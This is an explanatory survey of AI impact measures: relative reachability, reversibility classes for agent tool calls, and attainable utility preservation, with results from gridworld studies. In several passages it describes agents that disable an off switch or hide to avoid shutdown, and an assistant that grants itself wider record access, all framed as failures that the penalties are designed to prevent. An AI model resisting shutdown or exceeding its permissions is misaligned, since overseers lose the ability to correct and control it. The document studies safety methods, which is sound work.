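The tuning matters more for a metric that is meant to work across domains. For each penalty in each world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the penalty strength $\beta$, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one with the best performance. They measured performance with a score, hidden from the agent, that encoded what the designer wanted. A pass therefore means that some value of $\beta$ works in that world, and finding it required already knowing the right behaviour. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Krakovna suggested starting with a high $\beta$ and lowering it until the agent begins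 to do something useful. This relies on the agent being both useful and careful over a wide range of values. The box world had such a range, but she did not know whether more complex environments would.

In a fourth world, the agent could disable an off switch that might end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, relative reachability led the agent to disable the switch. Penalising gains in reachability as well as losses prevented this, but the same change brought back offsetting in the vase world. (The researchers did not test their stepwise version here, because their way of simulating it assumed a world without chance.)

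### Tasks that might come next

Relative reachability was a formula that seemed to fit the examples. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) tried to derive it from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may later want something else done in the same environment. On this view, a broken vase is a loss because someone may ask for flowers in it, and the state of the room would not matter if nobody were ever going to use it again.

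They gave the agent an extra reward for its ability to complete a possible future task, drawn at random with every state equally likely to be the goal. On its own this reward causes interference, since an eaten piece of sushi rules out future tasks with sushi. So they added a reference agent that starts from the baseline state, and the agent earns the reward for a future task only once both of them have reached the goal. In a world without chance, if the agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent $n'$, the task is worth

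$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}.$$

Suppose putting flowers in the vase would take the reference agent 3 steps but would take the agent 5, because it has left the vase in another room. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the task is worth 0.59 instead of 0.73. If the person would have eaten the sushi by default, $n'$ is infinite and tasks with that sushi are worth nothing, whatever the agent does. The difference between the reference agent's value and the agent's value is the relative reachability penalty for the task's goal state, so the two methods create the same incentives.

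Krakovna and colleagues also defined interference exactly. An extra reward creates an incentive to interfere if the agent could do better than the default policy when the task reward is set to zero. They proved that their method avoids this in worlds without chance. The definition is harder to apply when outcomes depend on chance. If a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time, the agent should leave the visitor alone on those occasions and leave the vase alone on all the others. Averaging over both cases doesn't specify either behavior, and outside a simulation nobody can check which case would have occurred.

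The 2020 paper also reversed the earlier preference for the stepwise baseline. An agent that has to go to the shop opens the front door, and wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise penalty counts this future damage against the agent when it opens the door, even if it later closes the door. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the open door and the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never left the house gives it a reason to close the door, which is also offsetting, but of a kind people want.

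So Krakovna and colleagues recommended the inaction baseline, run from the start of the episode, and relied on the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting. In the belt world, the designer should reward the agent for every step on which the vase is whole, rather than once for lifting it off. Someone therefore has to specify which effects belong to each task. On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan objected that this could be very hard for an ambitious task. If an AI finds a cure for cancer, people live longer and do things they otherwise would not have done, and a designer can hardly list all of that in a reward. Krakovna agreed and said she had no good answer. She was also dissatisfied with the inaction baseline for agents that run for a long time, because a world in which the agent never acted drifts ever further from the actual one.

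In the experiments, a reward for keeping the starting state reachable did no better than no extra reward, both in the box world and in two new puzzles where an agent collects coins and can get boxes stuck on the way. It led to 1, 2 and 3 side effects per episode with one, two and three boxes. The exact future-task reward reduced this to 0 with one and two boxes but ran out of memory with three. A neural network that estimated the future-task reward from a sample of goals could handle all three worlds, with 0.22, 0.53 and 1.04 side effects per episode. That is a large improvement on no extra reward, but some damage remained even in these toy worlds, and it increased with the number of boxes.

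### Three ways for a vase to break

Relative reachability averages over states, so the score depends on what someone has decided to count as a separate state. In the four-state room, breaking the vase scored 0.5. Suppose the model also distinguishes three permanent patterns of shards on the floor, and the robot can produce any of them. The vase now has four possible conditions and the robot has two positions, which makes eight states. After the robot breaks the vase into one pattern, it can reach only the 2 states with that pattern. It has lost the 2 states with the vase intact and the 4 with the other patterns, so the same act now scores 6/8, or 0.75.

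If each pattern occurs by chance with probability 1/3, a state with a given pattern has a reachability of only 1/3 to begin with, so losing it adds less to the total loss. That total is $2 + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 3.33$, which divided by 8 gives a score of about 0.42. The room and the people in it are the same whether the score is 0.42, 0.5 or 0.75.

The ranking of accidents can change too. Suppose the room also has a painting that is either whole or torn, and leave out the robot's position. With two conditions for each object, breaking the vase and tearing the painting both score 0.5. If the model includes three shard patterns that the robot can choose between, breaking the vase scores 0.75 and tearing the painting still scores 0.5. If it includes three tears instead, the scores are reversed. The same formula can therefore rank the two accidents differently in two domains simply because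 one domain's model describes vases in more detail.

Krakovna said on AXRP that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. This would merge the shard patterns, but it requires knowing what people care about. She hoped that an AI trained on tasks that people set would learn suitable features by itself. For example, a household robot would learn to represent vases and their colours, and designers could define the measure over those features. She had not tried this and did not know how difficult it would be.

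Krakovna and colleagues give another answer in an appendix to the original paper. They allow partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target, equal to $e^{-\delta}$ when the two are $\delta$ apart. If all shard patterns are at distance 0 from one another, the robot can in effect reach every broken state after breaking the vase, and it loses only the two intact states. But the average still runs over eight states, so the score is 0.25 instead of the original 0.5. Getting back to 0.5 would also require giving the duplicate states less weight.

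Using a representative sample of states instead of all of them makes the calculation feasible in larger worlds, but the score then depends on the sample. The future-tasks method instead requires choosing a list of tasks. If every state is equally likely to be a goal, "leave the shards in pattern two" counts as much as "leave the vase whole", and the score again depends just as much on how states are described. A list of tasks that people might actually set would be better. Krakovna and colleagues mention learning one from human feedback, in which case the list would reflect what those particular people want.

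### Eggs and bathwater

An agent will break eggs for an omelette despite the penalty if the reward is large enough. But with plain unreachability, breaking the first egg incurs the full penalty. As the Future of Life Institute explains, any further irreversible actions then go unpenalised, even setting fire to the kitchen. Relative reachability handles this better because burning the kitchen rules out far more states than breaking an egg. The designer must still choose $\beta$, which sets how heavily the penalty for broken eggs counts against the reward for omelettes.

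In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) imagined a robot whose fastest route goes through a shallow pool, and who would kick a bucket of water into the pool on the way. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If somebody has carefully balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, undoing the kick takes a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died, the kick can't be undone. The three buckets can look identical to the robot. Armstrong concluded that a measure of irreversible impact needs some information about human preferences.

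In the comments on Armstrong's post, Donald Hobson replied that the industrial bucket has different physical consequences. If the wrong salt balance would make a reactor explode, a model that includes the reactor can capture the difference without information about anyone's preferences. This seems right for the industrial bucket, but it doesn't help with the bathwater, which matters to the widow even if it never affects anything else. Krakovna accepted that a measure with no information about preferences could not tell the buckets apart. She thought a measure could still be worthwhile if it needed less of that information than learning human values in general.

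### Pain that leaves no trace

Suppose an action causes someone an hour of severe pain, after which the pain is gone and every state is as reachable as before. Relative reachability without discounting is then zero. If the victim remembers the pain, states without that memory can't be reached and the score is positive, but it reflects only the memory and would be no lower if the hour had been pleasant. Discounting adds a penalty for the delay before pain-free states can be reached again, so pain that takes ten steps to fade scores like a door that takes ten steps to reopen.

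The measure counts permanent harms, but its scores can be out of proportion to their severity. In a model where a vase is whole or broken and a person is alive or dead, breaking the vase and killing the person both score 0.5. Killing the person would score higher in a richer model that included states in which the person walks or talks. By the same reasoning, breaking the vase would score higher in a model that included many kinds of flowers it could hold. Krakovna and colleagues recognised that people value some states much more than others and suggested weighting states accordingly.

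$R$ also measures only what the agent itself can reach. A robot that locks someone in a room and keeps the key has put nothing out of its own reach, so without discounting it receives no penalty.

### When doing nothing means a crash

The self-driving car that crashes if it does nothing shows another weakness of the stepwise baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues pointed out themselves. Suppose the AI spills coffee on the seats while driving along a winding road. The penalty compares what happens if the AI does nothing from then on, with and without coffee on the seats. The car soon crashes in both cases, so the AI receives almost no penalty for the spill.

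They suggested "follow the road" as a better default but noted that such defaults are hard to define independently of the task. The 2020 paper assumes that somebody supplies one. Even "do nothing" is clear only in a gridworld, where it is one of the available moves. For a car, it could mean holding the wheel still, braking or handing over to the driver, and each gives a different score for the same spilled coffee. The default plays the same role in the formulas for harm, where changing it reversed the ranking of two medical treatments.

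### What became of the idea

Some later researchers kept the aim of these measures but dropped the sum over all states. In *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019), an agent learns from experience a quantity that tends to rise when something hard to reverse happens, such as a vase breaking. The agent receives a penalty for transitions that raise this quantity, and none for those it can readily reverse.

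As of 2021, nobody had run the test Krakovna considered basic in a more realistic setting, where an agent has to cross a simulated room by going around the vases. She told AXRP she would be surprised if the best eventual measure did not involve the options an action leaves open. She was much less sure about the baseline and thought there might be no elegant answer.

Robot planners have used a similar idea when the later tasks come from a known set. In an example from *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot has to put block A in a red region and then block B in a blue one. A planner that considers only the current task moves a spare block out of the way into the blue region, and must move it again for the second task. A planner that includes the expected effort of later tasks immediately puts the spare block where it won't be in the way later, which takes slightly more effort at first. It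 doesn't need to compare every state of the world, because the designers have specified the possible later tasks.

For AI agents that use software tools, *Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites relative reachability as a precedent but replaces the calculation with labels indicating whether a tool's effects can be undone.

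## Whether an action can be undone, and who decides

Relative reachability requires a model of every state an agent might reach. Developers of AI agents that use software tools often ask a simpler question before each tool call: can anyone undo this if it turns out to be a mistake? They usually answer with a label, which looks usable across domains because "can be undone" seems to mean the same thing in a hospital and a bank.

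People use "undo" for different things, though. *Restoration* brings back the exact earlier state, as when a programmer recovers a deleted file from version control. *Compensation* makes up for only part of an effect, as when an airline cancels a ticket and keeps a fee. Neither works for *disclosure*. If an assistant emails a patient's chart to a stranger who reads it, the stranger still knows what the chart said after the sent message is deleted.

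### Five classes for one deletion

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five Reversibility Classes:

| Class | Name | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent |
| R1 | Restorable | The agent can bring back the earlier state exactly |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost |
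| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unlimited effort |
| R4 | Irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate |

A call with several effects gets the highest class that applies, and an unrecognised call gets R4. Exact restoration requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the agent can write it back without anyone else's help, and that no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

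Under these conditions, the same delete command can fall into different classes. For the programmer's file, all three conditions hold, so the deletion is R1. If the bank's assistant can add a correcting entry to the ledger but cannot rewrite its history, the deletion is R2, because the customer's balance is corrected but the account shows an extra line. If the hospital has a backup of the allergy note that only its records office can restore, the deletion is R3. If it has no copy, the deletion is R4. Another hospital might let its assistant restore old versions of charts, which would make the deletion R1, but only until an outside pharmacy reads the incomplete chart and dispenses penicillin.

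Whether an action can be undone can also change over time. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), a classification of what actions in mobile apps do, gives the example of an online order. Before the goods ship, the customer can cancel, but afterwards they have to send the goods back.

### One email in several schemes

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, define similar classes by what it costs to undo an action when a user changes their mind halfway through a task. An action $a$ is reversible if some other action $a^{-1}$ cancels it exactly:

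$$a^{-1} \circ a = \mathrm{id},$$

which means that doing $a$ and then $a^{-1}$ leaves the world as it was. The only cost is that of performing $a^{-1}$. An action that changes nothing costs nothing to undo. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a follow-up can leave the world in a state that is "acceptable under the new specification", at a cost that no amount of clever planning can avoid. If an action is irreversible and conflicts with the user's new wishes, the agent cannot fully satisfy them. These results follow directly from the definitions, so they hold in every domain once somebody has assigned each action to a class.

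Researchers classify a sent email differently. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the agent can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026) takes the same view of a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) count sending email as an action that nobody can take back, because the recipients have read it. They draw the line "by consequence, not by mechanism". Waghmare and Sufi likewise assign R4 to any message that an agent deliberately delivers to outsiders.

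These researchers differ over whether a correction is a good enough remedy for a mistaken email, and that depends on the message. A correction works well if the email gave the wrong meeting room, but badly if it leaked a diagnosis. The choice of definition also affects statistics about AI agents. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the AI company Anthropic found only a tiny fraction of agents' actions had irreversible consequences, and gives messages to external recipients as an example. Under the definitions of Zhai and colleagues, many of those messages would be compensable rather than irreversible, so the fraction would be even smaller.

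### Scoring the way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace the classes with a number between 0 and 1. Before an agent changes anything, their program searches for a sequence of other tool calls that would undo the change. It relies on a list, written by hand for each domain, of which tool reverses which and how completely. An exact undo scores $w$, the list-writer's confidence in that entry. A compensating step scores $w(1-\ell)$, where the loss weight $\ell$ stands for a residue such as a cancellation fee. A step that uses something up for good, or that reaches someone outside the system, scores 0. The score of a whole sequence $\pi$ is that of its weakest step:

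$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

The program blocks any change that scores below 0.80. With $w = 0.95$, a compensating step with $\ell = 0.1$ scores $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$ and passes, but one with $\ell = 0.2$ scores 0.76 and is blocked.

Kang and colleagues tie loss weights to a unit that suits the domain, such as a share of a fee, a number of entries in an audit trail or a delay in days. Nothing makes a weight of 0.1 for a fee equivalent to a weight of 0.1 for a delay, so a single threshold may permit different amounts of loss. They looked at 996 decisions in simulated customer service where the program had at least one possible action to score. The table shows how often at least one of those actions met the threshold:

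| Threshold | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 36.6% | 100% | 98.7% |
| 0.90 | 17.6% | 48.9% | 98.7% |

The gap in scores may exist because changes to flight bookings are harder to undo than changes to retail orders. It may also come from the weights people chose for each domain, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

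The program also blocked many ordinary requests. In retail, it often refused to return or exchange delivered goods, which customers regularly ask for, because the list marks these as effects outside the system. In the airline tests, four of six models completed their tasks better with the program than without it, but that may have little to do with measuring reversibility. When Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses, the program blocked nearly every change, because the airline list has none. One model still improved by 0.087 points on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.080 under the full scoring system.

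### Where one reviewer changed the labels

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside software. They drafted this registry with AI help and assigned 333 tools to R0, 31 to R1, 18 to R2, 39 to R3 and 115 to R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, leaving two unrated for lack of evidence.

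| Registry label | Rated | Same | Higher | Lower |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 148 | 75 | 67 | 6 |

The ratings matched the registry for 58 of the 68 tools at the two ends of the scale, but for only 17 of the 80 in the middle. Of the 31 tools labelled restorable, Sufi moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4.

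Sufi helped write the study and knew the scheme, so this review does not measure how well people agree. Sufi gave the first nine ratings with explanations, then approved AI-proposed ratings for the other 139 tools in batches. AI had also helped draft the registry, so shared mistakes could have raised the match rate, while mistakes in the new suggestions could have lowered it. For example, one suggestion overlooked that a browser search tool can save its output to a file. The review does show which classes need clearer rules.

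The 51% match rate (75 out of 148) understates the rate for the whole registry, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, where the ratings nearly always matched. Weighting each class by its size in the registry gives a match rate of about 74%.

To measure agreement, several people would have to rate the same tools separately. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) did this for a related question, when to intervene in an agent's work. Three annotators applied one set of instructions to the same 56 actions and flagged 8, 6 and 15 of them. No action was flagged by all three. The first two annotators gave the same answer for 48 actions, or 86%, but mostly because both left most actions alone. Given how rarely each flagged anything, chance alone would produce 78% agreement. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

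$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.857 - 0.781}{1 - 0.781} \approx 0.35,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The other two pairs scored 0.09 and −0.18. Reversibility may be easier to judge than the right moment to intervene, but nobody can tell from Sufi's ratings.

Waghmare and Sufi also compared the registry with hints supplied by tool developers, who can mark a tool as read-only, destructive or able to affect the outside world. They assigned read-only tools to R0 and any other tools that can affect the outside world to R4. Of the rest, tools marked destructive became R3 and the others R1. The resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints. It was higher for 85 tools and lower for 33. No combination of hints produces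 R2, the class for compensable tools, so all 13 such tools in the comparison were bound to differ.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined the hints on 98,291 tools. Only 12.9% had a "destructive" hint that applied, because the hint is meaningless on a read-only tool. An agent cannot determine from any of the standard hints whether compensation is possible.

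### Restoring a file and losing a colleague's work

Some claims about recovery can be tested directly. In one experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a text file, a colleague then changed another paragraph, and the researchers tried to undo the agent's edit. They repeated this with four versions of the file, which differed in characters and line endings. Every time, restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's change, while a merge that compared the saved copy with both later edits removed only the agent's. When both had edited the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

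The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table erased that row while returning the database to exactly its original state. The recovery was perfect if judged only by whether the agent can get back to where it started.

Both cases depend on the choice of baseline. Restoring the saved copy returns the file to its starting state, whereas the merge is meant to produce the file as it would be now if the agent had never touched it. People who share files with an agent usually want the second, but it is harder to work out.

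Other tests showed that whether an action can be undone can depend on conditions the labels leave out. The registry assigns the label R1 to saving a version with the program Git. The documented undo command worked in ordinary cases, but when a merge was still pending, it restored the files without the markers that record the merge. When the researchers reopened a closed browser tab, Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. All three lost the text in a rich-text editor.

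The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims and ran them on made-up files, finishing each edit before starting the next. So the results don't show how often recovery fails in practice. But a single failure is enough to refute a label that means restoration always works.

### Who may restore, who has seen it, and what is good enough

Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences in the review to assumptions about who can carry out the recovery, whether outsiders have observed the change, and whether a possible failure counts. The many moves from R1 to R2 also raise the question of how much residue an action can leave and still count as undone.

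Who can restore a record is a matter of fact, but it depends on the institution's permissions. The rating also depends on who is acting. The deletion is R3 for the hospital's assistant but R1 for a clerk in the records office, and a change in the assistant's permissions could make it R1 for the assistant too.

Whether anyone has seen the change is also a matter of fact, but often nobody can check it. Trofimov and Novikov describe a company that withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it. The company can cancel the offer but can't undo the supplier's reaction, which it may never hear about. Somebody also has to decide which observers count. *From Interaction to Impact* notes that cancelling an online order may trigger a confirmation email. Waghmare and Sufi ignore such incidental notifications and classify the cancellation by whether the agent can restore the order. A reviewer who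 counts the email as disclosure will choose a higher class while agreeing about what happened.

Someone has to judge what residue is acceptable. For R2, Waghmare and Sufi require that the *principal*, the party on whose authority the agent acts, accept the difference. Zhai and colleagues refer to the user's specification. Neither definition depends on whether the other people affected accept the result. The bank may be satisfied with correcting a balance on Thursday, but a customer whose rent payment bounced on Tuesday may not be.

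Even the factual part does not fit on one scale, according to Trofimov and Novikov. Deleting a record twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but it matters whether the deletion comes before or after a colleague's edit. Adding 1 to a counter changes the total each time, but the order of additions makes no difference. An assistant that receives no confirmation can safely repeat a deletion, but repeating a payment may charge the customer twice.

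### Lost menus and missed funerals

Suppose an airline's assistant cancels 10,000 bookings by mistake, and the airline rebooks everyone within two days and pays each passenger a fixed sum. If the airline accepts that outcome, every cancellation is compensable, even though some passengers have missed funerals. Suppose also that a hospital's assistant deletes the only copy of an expired canteen menu. That deletion is R4 even though it harms nobody.

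Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility should not replace an assessment of severity, because a compensable action can hurt people before the compensation arrives. Their classes also don't measure the size of a loss. If a hospital loses one old menu, 500 old menus or the only copy of a patient's scans, the loss is R4 in every case.

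## How far an action changes what agents can achieve

*Attainable utility preservation*, a method from Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives an action a graded score instead of a reversibility class. An agent's *attainable utility* for a goal is the most value it could obtain by pursuing that goal from now on. The method penalises an action by how far it changes the attainable utilities for a list of goals, so an action that removes something many goals depend on receives a larger penalty than one that removes something few depend on.

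### A penalty measured in goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) set out the formula in *Conservative Agency*. They start from a designer whose reward function $R$ may leave out something she cares about. She adds a list of *auxiliary goals*, $R_1, \dots, R_n$, each with its own reward function. The list need not include the goal she really has in mind, and the researchers generated theirs at random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the agent's attainable utility for goal $i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursues that goal as well as it can. With $\varnothing$ for the no-op,

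$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing),$$

and the agent maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}.$$

The penalty strength $\lambda$ loosely reflects how wrong the designer thinks her reward might be. Dividing the penalty by the scale makes it a share of everything the agent could have achieved, so multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten doesn't change it.

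Suppose the robot in the room with the vase has three auxiliary goals: putting flowers in the vase, cleaning the floor and getting to its charger. If it does nothing, its attainable utilities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. If it walks through the vase, they become 0, 0.5 (the shards slow the cleaning) and 0.6. The penalty is $0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9$ and the scale is 2.0, so the share is 0.45. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in the experiments, breaking the vase reduces the robot's reward by 0.30. A deduction of about 0.125 was enough to make the detour worthwhile in the earlier calculation, so the robot goes round the vase, provided the deduction for ordinary steps is close to zero.

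A share depends on the list of goals, so the same share can mean different things in different domains. Suppose the designer adds seven goals that have nothing to do with the vase, each with an attainable utility of 0.6. The scale rises to 6.2, the share falls to 0.145 and the penalty for breaking the vase is only 0.10. The robot now takes the short cut, although neither the room nor $\lambda$ has changed.

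Scaling does give $\lambda$ one fixed reference point, at 1. In most of the gridworlds, reaching the goal square earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Ending the episode reduces every auxiliary utility to zero, so the penalty equals the scale and the agent gets $1 - \lambda$ for finishing. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never finishes, whichever random goals are on the list. A designer can tell from this which values make the agent useless, but not which smaller value would make it safe.

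### Why gains count as well as losses

Relative reachability is a special case of this method. If the auxiliary goals are "be in state $z$" for every possible state $z$, each attainable utility is the reachability of that state. The version of relative reachability that Turner and colleagues tested uses these goals, counts only losses, and measures them against a world where the agent never acted. Their own method allows any list of goals, compares each action with doing nothing at that step, and penalises gains as well as losses.

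Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses in what an agent can achieve, even though the designer would be glad if the agent became better at what she wants. They do this to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that is switched off can achieve nothing, so if its operators are about to switch it off, hiding from them keeps its attainable utilities higher than they would otherwise have been. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

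A penalty that looks only one step ahead can miss a large change in what an agent can achieve. Suppose the agent will be shut down in two steps unless it disables its off switch, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. With $\gamma = 0.996$, disabling the switch now gives an attainable utility of 250. Doing nothing for one step gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although staying on yields 250 more than shutting down. Turner and colleagues solve this by simulating several steps of inaction after each choice, much as Krakovna and colleagues did for delayed damage.

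"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" compares versions of its method in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid a different behavior in each: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
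| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| One-step comparison | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains. The results therefore support those two design choices more than they support using random goals.

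A penalty on gains is a flawed measure of harm because it also applies to beneficial actions. If a hospital assistant gives itself access to every ward's records, it doesn't make anything impossible that was possible before, so only a penalty on gains applies. But an assistant that repairs the hospital's broken backup system also becomes able to do more, so the same penalty applies even though the repair makes everyone safer. A high score means that an action changes a lot, which may be a reason to check it, but the action could be very good.

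### Why random goals might protect the right one

Random goals contain no information about what the designer wants, so it is surprising that protecting them should protect her. Turner explained why it might in a series of blog posts. In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) observes that a traffic jam matters a lot to a late commuter but to hardly anyone else. Another post, *Value Impact*, distinguishes *value impact*, which matters to agents with particular goals, from *objective impact*, which matters to agents with almost any goal.

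The post describes hypothetical robots that care only about collections of pebbles. If all their pebbles turn into obsidian, the robots lose everything they value, but a human loses nothing. A meteor hitting the Earth is a disaster for the humans there and also for the robots, because a destroyed robot can't collect pebbles.

The case for a general measure then runs as follows:

1. Some events change the prospects of agents with almost any goal.
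2. Attainable utilities for different goals therefore tend to rise and fall together.
3. The designer's intended goal tends to rise and fall with the others.
4. So an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the intended one.
5. The designer can then correct the agent's reward later without having lost much.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), relies on the same idea. If the argument works, a designer in any domain could use the measure without first working out what people there value. *Reframing Impact*, from the blog series, describes an impact measure as a safeguard that might stop a powerful agent with a flawed goal from ruining things "without assuming anything about the objective".

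### How many goals are "almost any"?

There are infinitely many possible goals, so "almost any" means nothing without a probability distribution over them. *Value Impact* relies on one when it sets aside agents that like every outcome equally for having "low measure under reasonable distributions", so someone has to decide which distributions are reasonable.

Turner's distinction can be quantified using the auxiliary goals from the gridworld experiments, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent could bring about any of $n$ conditions, and an event leaves only one of them possible. The agent loses something unless the remaining condition is the one its goal rewards most, so the event is bad for $(n-1)/n$ of these goals. If a vase is either whole or broken, breaking it is bad for half of them. A meteor that leaves only one of 1,000 conditions possible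 is bad for 99.9%.

But the numbers depend on how the model describes the world, just as relative reachability scores do. With three shard patterns, the vase has four possible conditions, and breaking it is bad for three quarters of goals. The average loss, ignoring the time it takes to reach each condition, is

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{1}{2},$$

which rises from about 0.17 with two conditions to 0.30 with four. With enough detail about shards, breaking a vase would matter to almost any goal.

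In the comments on *Value Impact*, Turner declined to draw an exact line between the two kinds of impact. He expected any natural event to affect either a very low or a very high percentage of agents. Another commenter's example seems to fall in between. A non-transferable 100-dollar voucher for one chain of video-game shops helps anyone whose goals involve those shops, which is more than a few agents but far from all of them.

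Cash is a harder case for a universal measure. A reader pointed out that cash would be useless on the robots' planet if the robots traded only in pebbles. Turner agreed that the importance of resources such as cash is "highly context-dependent", and according to the post, finding 100 dollars matters only to agents at that place and time. Objective impact is meant to be independent of an agent's goals, but it still depends on the setting, so the same event can have a large objective impact in one domain and hardly any in another.

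### When the intended goal is unlike the rest

Turner and colleagues found some evidence that attainable utilities are correlated. In the crate world, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. If goals were unrelated, we would expect to need an enormous number to find one that resembled the designer's. The two-condition vase shows why so few might be enough. Each random goal has an even chance of favouring the whole vase, so the chance that at least one of five does is $1 - (1/2)^5$, or about 97%.

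This works because the vase is one of very few things in the model. Suppose instead that a hospital's database holds a million records, and each random goal gives every record a random weight. Deleting one record then changes the attainable utility for a typical goal by about a millionth, whether the record is a penicillin-allergy note or a canteen menu. But the allergic patient's interests depend mostly on that one note. In Turner's terms, deleting it has a large value impact and a tiny objective impact. Many serious harms likewise matter enormously to one person and very little to anyone else.

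Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, made the distribution over goals an explicit part of the problem. In their version, the agent learns its true goal only at some later time $t$, and until then it knows only that the goal comes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. They proved that the best it can do before time $t$ is to maximise

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t} \gamma^i \bar R(s_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\, \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t)\right].$$

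The first term is the reward the agent receives in the meantime under $\bar R$, the average of all the goals in $\mathcal{D}$. The second term contains $\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t)$, the agent's attainable utility from state $s_t$, averaged over the same goals and rescaled. A restaurant faces this problem when it stocks ingredients for a range of likely orders before the first customer arrives.

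The theorem holds for any bounded distribution, so it applies in a hospital as well as in a restaurant. But an agent guided by it will protect whatever $\mathcal{D}$ contains, in proportion to its probability and value. If the hospital's distribution gives all records the same weight, the agent will protect menus as carefully as allergy notes. Someone who knows what hospitals do has to supply a distribution that gives allergy notes more weight.

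*Conservative Agency* had already speculated that in environments an agent can only partly observe, a few goals related to the task would be enough for the auxiliary list. In its example, a factory robot is trained to handle vases, clean and make widgets, and those three goals then become the auxiliary list for a more ambitious job. The designer would not have to list every possible accident, but she would have to know which tasks matter in a factory.

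The argument also relies on the agent's ability to achieve things as a stand-in for people's. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that this method protects the agent's own future options. Like relative reachability, the method can therefore miss the harm when a robot locks someone in a room and keeps the key.

### SafeLife

The largest test of the method, in 2020, used a game called SafeLife. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. A SafeLife agent moves through a large grid, creating and destroying cells, and can disrupt a moving pattern just by coming near it. The grids have billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds.

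In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) rewarded agents either for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. Agents earned no reward for green patterns. The researchers measured side effects as the distance between the green cells at the end of an episode and what they would have been without the agent. The agent was not given this score.

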